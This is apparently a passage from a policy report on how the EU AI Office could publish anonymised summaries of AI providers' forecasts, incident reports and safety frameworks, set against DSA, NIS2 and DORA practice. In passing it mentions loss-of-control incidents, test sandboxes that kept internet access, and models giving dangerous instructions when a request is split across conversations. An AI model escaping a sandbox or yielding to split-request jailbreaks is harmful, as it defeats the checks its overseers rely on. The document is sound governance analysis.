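In March 2026, the Taskforce discussed having the Commission use aggregate forecasts from across the industry. The idea builds on Measure 1.1 of the Code, which already required signatories to forecast when their models will reach a new risk tier, though Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* calls this duty a proposal. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* also describes forecasting as a key topic of the meeting.

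The process would have four steps:

1. Providers receive the same set of questions about future levels of risk, perhaps twice a year.
2. Each provider answers, using what it knows about its own research and plans.
3. Someone removes the names from the answers.
4. The answers are combined into one estimate for the industry.

A signatory could then use the estimate in its own Framework, as Measure 1.1 allows. It would still have to consider its own models, because a company far behind the leaders might reach the next tier long after the industry as a whole.

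The questions would need common definitions. Each provider sets its own risk tiers, so asking when it expects to reach the "next tier" would produce answers about different things. Asking about a specific ability, such as carrying out a large cyberattack on a well-protected network without human help, would be better because the answers could be compared with each other and later checked against events.

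How the answers are combined also matters. Suppose five providers expect a model to reach this level in 4, 6, 9, 12 and 30 months. The median, or middle answer, is 9 months, while the mean is about 12 because the one late answer raises it. For a government preparing its defences, the most important figure may be 4 months, since a single model could be enough to cause harm. But publishing the earliest answer could expose the leading company's plans, and even an average can sometimes reveal one company's answer.

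A pooled forecast could give the public information that outside experts do not have. Providers have seen their unreleased models and know what they plan to train next. The public learned of OpenAI's research prototype, for example, only because of the Hugging Face breach. A provider could use this knowledge in its forecast without disclosing that an unreleased model exists.

Anonymity would probably make the answers more honest. A company might otherwise give a late date to avoid scrutiny or an early one to impress investors, but it would gain little publicly from either if only the average were published. However, outsiders could not hold a company to account for poor forecasts. The AI Office could check each company's record if it kept the names, but signatories might then worry that it would use their answers in enforcement. Having an independent organisation collect the forecasts could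 reduce this worry, but would make them harder for the Office to check.

### The status of the forecast, and a public alternative

No decision on the idea appears to have been made public by early December 2026, nine months after the meeting, and neither of CADE's accounts of the July meeting mentions it. The Office may have started collecting answers privately or dropped the idea. It is also unclear who would see the result. It would probably go to the Office and the signatories, since it is meant to help signatories write their Frameworks, and nothing in Measure 1.1 requires them to publish it.

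The Forecasting Research Institute, which briefed the Taskforce, has started publishing its own forecasts. On 11 September, its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard that covers AI-related catastrophes, biological risks, cyber risks and other harms. The forecasts come from a group of AI models. Each model searches the web, gives a probability and provides a short rationale with its main sources, according to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The dashboard updates weekly and shows how the risks would change if AI progressed faster or slower than expected.

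The dashboard shows that a combined risk forecast can be published frequently. It does not replace a forecast by providers, because the AI models work from sources they can find online. Having both would be useful. If providers expected dangerous abilities much sooner than forecasters who relied on public information, this would suggest that the providers had seen something in their laboratories that others had not.

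The public now hears mostly from individual company leaders, whose views may be unusual. The Forecasting Research Institute cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of a 25 percent chance of human extinction within the next few decades. It contrasts this with experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. These questions differ, and the Taskforce's would be narrower, but a pooled forecast could at least show whether the providers broadly agree.

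### Recommendations without visible evidence

Through guidance, the Office can share what it learns from supervision with the companies that need it, without naming the provider involved. A provider that reads the Office's caution about marginal-risk clauses can rewrite its own clause even if it doesn't know whose Framework prompted the concern. Guidance also reaches companies that have not signed the Code, and it avoids embarrassing a provider that admitted a problem in confidence.

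However, the public cannot tell from a recommendation how common the underlying problem is. Researchers also cannot check whether the Office interpreted its evidence correctly, or whether the problem has become less common a year later.

For this reason, readers can learn more about supervision from the Commission's news items than from its guidance. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from 25 November, reported that panel members had contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about loss-of-control incidents. Readers could connect the panel's work to particular incidents, although the Commission did not publish the answers.

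Private advisers fill part of the gap, as Mätzler did when he explained what the first requests showed about the Office's expectations. He contrasts the requests with a very cooperative approach before August 2026. His firm can compare what several clients received, which an outside researcher cannot do. But a lawyer who advises providers will select the lessons that matter to those providers, and may have to keep the rest confidential. The Office could have published the same expectations itself and explained them more fully.

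The Office could also say briefly what each recommendation is based on, such as a review of signatories' Frameworks, questions received at a workshop, or published research alone. Readers would then know whether the Office had seen a problem itself, though not how common it was. Having to document the basis might lead officials to issue less guidance or wait too long for better evidence. But one sentence would be little extra work, and the Office could still warn early by saying that the warning was based on a concern and not yet on a finding.

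## How aggregate findings could be published

Regulators in other fields already turn companies' confidential reports into public summaries, and Article 78 of the AI Act would generally allow the AI Office to do the same. The main difficulty is that the Office supervises very few companies. A summary of thousands of incidents at banks does not identify any one bank, but if eight AI companies reported five incidents between them, readers could often guess who had reported what. In a quiet year, the total might be the only figure the Office could safely publish, though it could still describe the lessons in words.

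### Three existing systems

Three EU laws provide for regular summaries of what companies report about risks or incidents.

| | Digital Services Act, Article 35(2) | NIS2, Article 23(9) | DORA, Article 22(2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Very large online platforms and search engines | Organisations in critical sectors, such as energy and health | Banks, insurers and other financial firms |
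| Who receives the reports | The Commission and a national regulator | A national authority or incident response team | A national financial supervisor |
| Who combines them | The European Board for Digital Services, with the Commission | National contact points, then ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The three European Supervisory Authorities |
| How often | Every year | National summaries every three months, ENISA's findings every six | Every year |
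| What the law requires | A public report on recurrent risks and best practices | Findings for two networks of officials and experts, with no duty to publish | An anonymised report on incidents |
| Whether the summary names companies | Yes | No | No |

The DSA is closest in subject to the AI Act's rules on models. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), in which national regulators work with the Commission, adopted its second yearly report on 1 July. The report draws on the risk assessments that 23 platforms and two search engines submitted between February 2025 and February 2026, along with audits, studies and contributions from civil society groups. The Board indicates roughly how common a risk is, noting for instance that every provider identified risks from illegal content on its service and nearly all reported risks from illegal or unsafe products. It also quotes companies by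 name, including Temu, which warned that traders outside the EU might not know European product-safety law.

However, this report summarises published risk assessments, not confidential ones. Article 42 of the DSA requires platforms to publish their assessments without undue delay, so the Board could quote companies without revealing anything new about them.

The Board also does not rank the companies or assess whether they comply with the law, and it has not yet identified any best practices, although Article 35(2) calls for them. Two civil society groups, Liberties and EPD, have drawn firmer conclusions from the platforms' own reports. In *From First to Second Iteration*, they compared the first two rounds and found no substantive progress in how platforms deal with risks to elections and public debate.

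The platforms' duty to publish may therefore be more useful to the public than the Board's summary. The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 42, so if the AI Office published a similar overview, readers could not check it against the providers' full reports.

Reporting under the European Union's *NIS 2 directive* (2022) starts from confidential information. An organisation must warn its national authority or response team within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant cybersecurity incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally send a final report a month after that notification. The national summaries for ENISA contain anonymised totals that cover both incidents and near misses.

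ENISA publishes more than NIS2 requires, including anonymised incident statistics in an online tool called CIRAS. Under a separate law, telecom operators report incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to ENISA for its yearly public report. The latest edition, *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (2025), covers the number, causes and severity of incidents and tracks the hours of service that users lost.

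ENISA (2026) also publishes a broader yearly report, the *Threat Landscape*. Hinton's (2026) *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026 Separates Volume From Impact* reports that the September edition covers 8,257 incidents, 51.3 percent of which were attacks that flood a website or service with traffic. The *Threat Landscape* is an imperfect example of aggregation because the 2025 edition, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Attacks Aimed at EU Targeted OT, Says Cybersecurity Agency*, mixed publicly known incidents with ones that EU countries and members of an information-sharing programme had reported to ENISA.

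The best example for the AI Office to follow is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers the computer systems of financial firms. A firm must report a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It then sends an intermediate and a final report. The national supervisor passes the details to the EU's three authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets. These authorities must report each year on at least the number of incidents, their nature and impact, the remedies and the costs.

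The first edition, the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), covers 3,383 incidents. System failures contributed to 51 percent of them and cybersecurity problems to only 10 percent. About 29 percent began with a failure at another organisation, such as a supplier, and around a third affected more than one country. A bank can learn from these figures that its suppliers deserve as much attention as hackers, without knowing which other banks had problems.

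### Why few providers make this harder

The report gives an average of 0.18 incidents per firm, which implies that DORA covers about 19,000 firms. The Code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover only 5 to 15 providers.

Even in finance, aggregate findings about a small group can reveal details about its members. European Pensions' *Pensions sector among least affected by major ICT incidents in 2025* reports that pension funds recorded only a handful of incidents. The European Supervisory Authorities also disclosed that human error caused none of them. Anyone who knew that a particular fund had reported an incident could therefore rule out human error as the reported cause, even though the report names no fund.

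This would be much harder for the AI Office. Suppose eight providers send it five incident reports in a year, and it sorts them into four categories.

| Category | Reports (invented) | Published if the minimum is three |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity breach | 2 | Withheld |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 1 | Withheld |
| Serious harm to health | 1 | Withheld |
| Breach of fundamental rights | 1 | Withheld |
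| Total | 5 | 5 |

Suppose also that newspapers have linked one company's model to a long power cut. If the Office published the full table, readers could be almost certain that the single infrastructure report came from that company. They would learn that the company had reported the power cut as a serious incident, which could interest anyone thinking of suing it, and that the other seven providers had reported nothing similar. The single health report would be harder to attribute if no such case had made the news.

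A minimum-count rule is a common way to prevent this. The publisher withholds any figure below a set number. With a minimum of three, it would withhold the figures for all four categories and publish only the total.

Merging categories would not help. If the Office combined the three categories with one report each, readers could subtract that group from the total and work out that there were two cybersecurity breaches. The Office would need at least six reports to publish two groups of three or more, and it has five.

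The total would still be useful. Five reports would show that at least some providers were using the reporting system, while zero reports after a year of well-known incidents would suggest that providers were interpreting their duty to report too narrowly.

The rule should count companies as well as reports. If one provider sent four of the five reports, it could subtract them from the total and learn that its seven competitors sent only one between them. A single company can also distort a small category. In the DORA report, one firm inflated the count for its small sector by applying the reporting criteria differently from others for much of the year.

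Averages can reveal individual answers too. If *n* companies each give a figure and the Office publishes the mean, anyone who knows all the figures except one can calculate the last:

x_n = n × mean − (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_(n−1))

Suppose the Office announces that eight providers took nine days on average to report an incident. If seven of them know that their own times total 42 days, they can calculate that the eighth took 8 × 9 − 42 = 30 days.

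Seven competitors are unlikely to pool their answers in private, but they might all have published them. An outsider could then do the same calculation and learn the eighth company's answer. A company that knows only its own answer can work out only the average of the other seven, but in a group of two it would learn its competitor's exact answer.

If the Office had rounded the average to the nearest day, that would have given some protection, because the true mean could be anywhere between 8.5 and 9.5 days and the eighth company could have taken between 26 and 34. The median protects outliers better, because it would be the same whether the slowest company took 30 days or 300. The same applies to the pooled forecasts that the Signatory Taskforce has discussed.

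Repeated publication can also reveal what a single company's Framework contains. Suppose the Office reported that five of eight Frameworks contained a certain clause, and then, after another company had signed the Code, that six of nine did. Unless an existing signatory had changed its Framework, the new signatory's must contain the clause. Unanimous findings disclose something about every company they cover, as when the Board wrote that all platforms had identified risks from illegal content. That disclosure did no harm only because the platforms' reports were already public.

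### Ways to publish more than a total

One solution is to wait and combine several years of reports. In the invented example, suppose the Office receives six more reports in the second year: three about cybersecurity, two about infrastructure and one about harm to health. Over the two years, it would have reports of five cybersecurity breaches, three infrastructure failures and, if it combined health with fundamental rights, three cases of harm to people. All three groups would meet the minimum. The next table would have to cover a new period, because readers could subtract one table from another if the periods overlapped.

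Waiting also makes the data more reliable. The European Supervisory Authorities included only incidents for which they had a final report by 5 February 2026. This left out about 15 percent of the incidents that firms had notified in 2025, but it avoided counting cases that might later turn out not to be major. Delay would be a bigger drawback in AI than in banking, since providers might have replaced every model in a two-year table before it appeared.

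Grouping incidents by cause rather than harm could also make them harder to match to particular companies, because news coverage often starts with the harm. The DORA report sorts causes into malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human errors and external events. However, other companies learn little from such broad categories. If a bank reads that system failures caused half of all incidents, it still does not know which of its systems to check.

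Written lessons can be more informative than figures while revealing less about the companies involved. In the DSA report, the Board describes sellers who return to online marketplaces after making superficial changes to their products, and social media users who trade restricted goods using emojis and slang. A platform can act on either description without knowing where the problem occurred. The DORA report is much vaguer about remedies. It describes firms restoring their services first and then improving their monitoring and testing, which most banks would have guessed.

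The AI Office would need to be at least as specific as the Board. For example, it could write that several test environments failed because a program inside them still had an internet connection, and advise providers to check for this. The advice would be useful even if the Office had seen the problem only twice and a minimum-count rule kept it from publishing the number.

A provider could also consent to publication. This would remove most of the difficulty with trade secrets, since they belong to the provider, but the Office would still have to consider public security. Companies would probably agree more readily to flattering findings. To limit this, the Office could ask all providers to approve the same set of statements at the same time, and publish how many refused. Under NIS2, an authority that wants to tell the public about a significant incident must first consult the organisation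 concerned, but does not need its agreement.

Once an incident is widely known, the Office has less reason to report it only as part of a total. The European Supervisory Authorities anonymised their statistics but named two events. One was an outage of the eurozone's central payment and settlement services in February 2025, caused by an extremely rare hardware fault. The other was the blackout in Spain and Portugal that April, when major banks' data centres kept running on backup power but shops' card terminals ran out of battery or lost their connection. The report does not identify two other events, in May, that also affected several firms.

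The AI Office could publish a similar account of the Hugging Face breach. In the invented example, it could describe the power cut by name and then mention four other reports, which would be clearer than giving a total of five that included an already public incident.

However, if the Office named companies only after the press had done so, a company that kept quiet would be better off than one that published its own mistakes. NIS2 avoids this by letting authorities inform the public when this is necessary to prevent or deal with a significant incident, or when disclosure is otherwise in the public interest, even if the press has not reported it.

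### Published proposals

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier* (Martino Lena, November 2026) proposes a public taxonomy of providers' safety decisions. The taxonomy would list the points in a model's life at which a provider has to make a judgment that better science cannot settle, such as when to stop testing or what counts as a conclusive evaluation. The AI Office would own the list. Providers would still decide for themselves at each point and would explain which choice they had made. Lena suggests including the taxonomy in the next revision of the Code.

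Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra's dangerous capabilities. The model sometimes refused a task, which could mean either that it was unable to do it or that its safety training had stopped it. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, so its results were more likely to overstate the danger than to understate it. Another company could reasonably count them as failures, which would make its model look less dangerous even if it behaved identically. Readers who compared the two scores without knowing this would draw the wrong conclusion.

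The taxonomy would make some aggregate findings much easier to publish. The Office could report, for example, that five of eight providers counted refusals as successes. A company would struggle to call this a trade secret, because it reveals a choice about how to interpret a test rather than a valuable technique. A first version could also rely on public documents, as Martino Lena's examples do.

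Martino Lena proposes that the Office identify providers whose choices consistently differ from those of others and find out why. Among eight providers, a consistent outlier would often be recognisable even in anonymised findings, so the Office might have to keep this part of its analysis confidential or name the company.

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives a safety reason for comparing providers. It distinguishes the failure of one widely used model from "multi-model" risks, in which several models fail in the same way, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. If all the models shared a weakness, it might appear as a minor problem in eight Model Reports, and only someone who had read them all would realise that a company could not avoid the weakness by switching suppliers.

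*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers. A company that adopted every leading practice in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median. This result does not identify any company, but it shows that current frameworks are weak and that each developer could improve a lot by copying the others. The AI Office could repeat the exercise with the unredacted Frameworks, although it would first have to decide whether its scores could be mistaken for findings on compliance. Article 56(6) might provide a legal basis for publishing the results for signatories.

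Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to share information about incidents with the public and vulnerable companies. They argue that most of the resources spent on a report go into producing it, and that these are almost entirely wasted if the report sits unread in an agency with little authority. They also suggest periodic reporting for less urgent incidents. A fixed reporting cycle would give the Office a regular date for publishing a summary.

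The proposal to let companies combine reports before submitting them seems less suitable for the AI Office than the DORA approach, in which the authorities receive individual reports and combine them later. If the Office received only combined figures, it could not check whether two companies had counted the same kind of event differently, or ask a provider what had gone wrong.

### Objections

A finding can help attackers even if it names no company. If the AI Office announced that several models gave dangerous instructions when a user split a request across separate conversations, someone could try this on every major model in an afternoon. If financial supervisors announced that some banks had a weak login system, a criminal would still have to find out which of thousands of banks had it. The small number of AI providers therefore strengthens the security objection as well as the confidentiality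 one.

The Office could delay publication until providers had fixed the problem, or give providers the details and publish only a general warning. Cybersecurity agencies already share different information with different audiences. ENISA marks its *Threat Landscape* "TLP:CLEAR", which means anyone may share it, but gives its six-monthly NIS2 findings to national officials and response teams.

Aggregation better addresses concerns about trade secrets. The European Supervisory Authorities even published information about costs, which many firms would want to keep private. About half of the incidents had reportedly cost nothing or less than €1,000, a figure that does not reveal any one bank's losses. The AI Office could not always provide the same anonymity, particularly with averages of commercially sensitive figures, such as how much computation each provider uses for safety tests. It could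 leave those averages out and still publish most of what the public needs.

Publication might also make providers less candid, and a promise of anonymity is not very reassuring when there are only eight providers. NIS2 gives organisations some legal protection by stating that notifying an incident does not in itself increase their liability. The Commission similarly states that a report under the AI Act is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this assurance is in a template, not in the Act.

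Experience with DORA suggests that anonymity alone does not produce complete reports. Firms left the cost field blank for about 15 percent of incidents and reported zero costs for almost 40 percent. The European Supervisory Authorities suspect that some of these answers were wrong, because firms should have included the working time of staff who dealt with the incident. Confusion in the first year of reporting could explain this, and it does not show that publication made firms less honest. The AI Office could reduce providers' uncertainty by announcing its publication rules in advance, so that a company writing a report would know which facts might become public and in what form.

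Counts can mislead even if every report is honest. *Incident Reporting* (2026), by Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, criticises ENISA's CIRAS statistics for this reason. For years, system failures were by far the most common cause of incidents in those statistics, but in 2025 malicious actions overtook them. ENISA's figures did not show whether attacks had increased or reporting had changed. In CERT.at's own data, voluntary reports involved malicious activity much more often than mandatory ones, so a rise in voluntary reporting could have produced the same shift. A small country that collected reports of minor incidents could also outweigh several larger countries in the totals. CERT.at concluded that the figures were unfit for decision-making.

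Other official figures have similar problems. Traffic-flooding attacks account for more than half of the incidents in ENISA's figures, but Hinton reports that operators in critical sectors describe these attacks as "noise". In finance, one failure at a shared supplier can lead to dozens of reports from small banks, and the European Supervisory Authorities warn that the number of incidents does not by itself measure risk.

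The AI Office's figures could be too low if signatories grouped similar incidents in one report. They could also rise for reasons unrelated to safety, such as better monitoring.

CERT.at recommends continuing to publish statistics but improving them by labelling figures according to the law under which they were collected, separating significant incidents from minor ones, and showing how much countries differ without naming them. EU countries also agreed on common templates for incident reports in May 2026, according to the European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026).

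The AI Office has an easier task than ENISA here because it receives reports directly, already has a single template, and has staff who can read every report instead of relying on national totals. It could publish the number of providers and models alongside the number of incidents, and explain any large change in a sentence. For example, if reports rose from five to ten because providers had started to include near misses, readers without that explanation might wrongly conclude that AI had become twice as dangerous.
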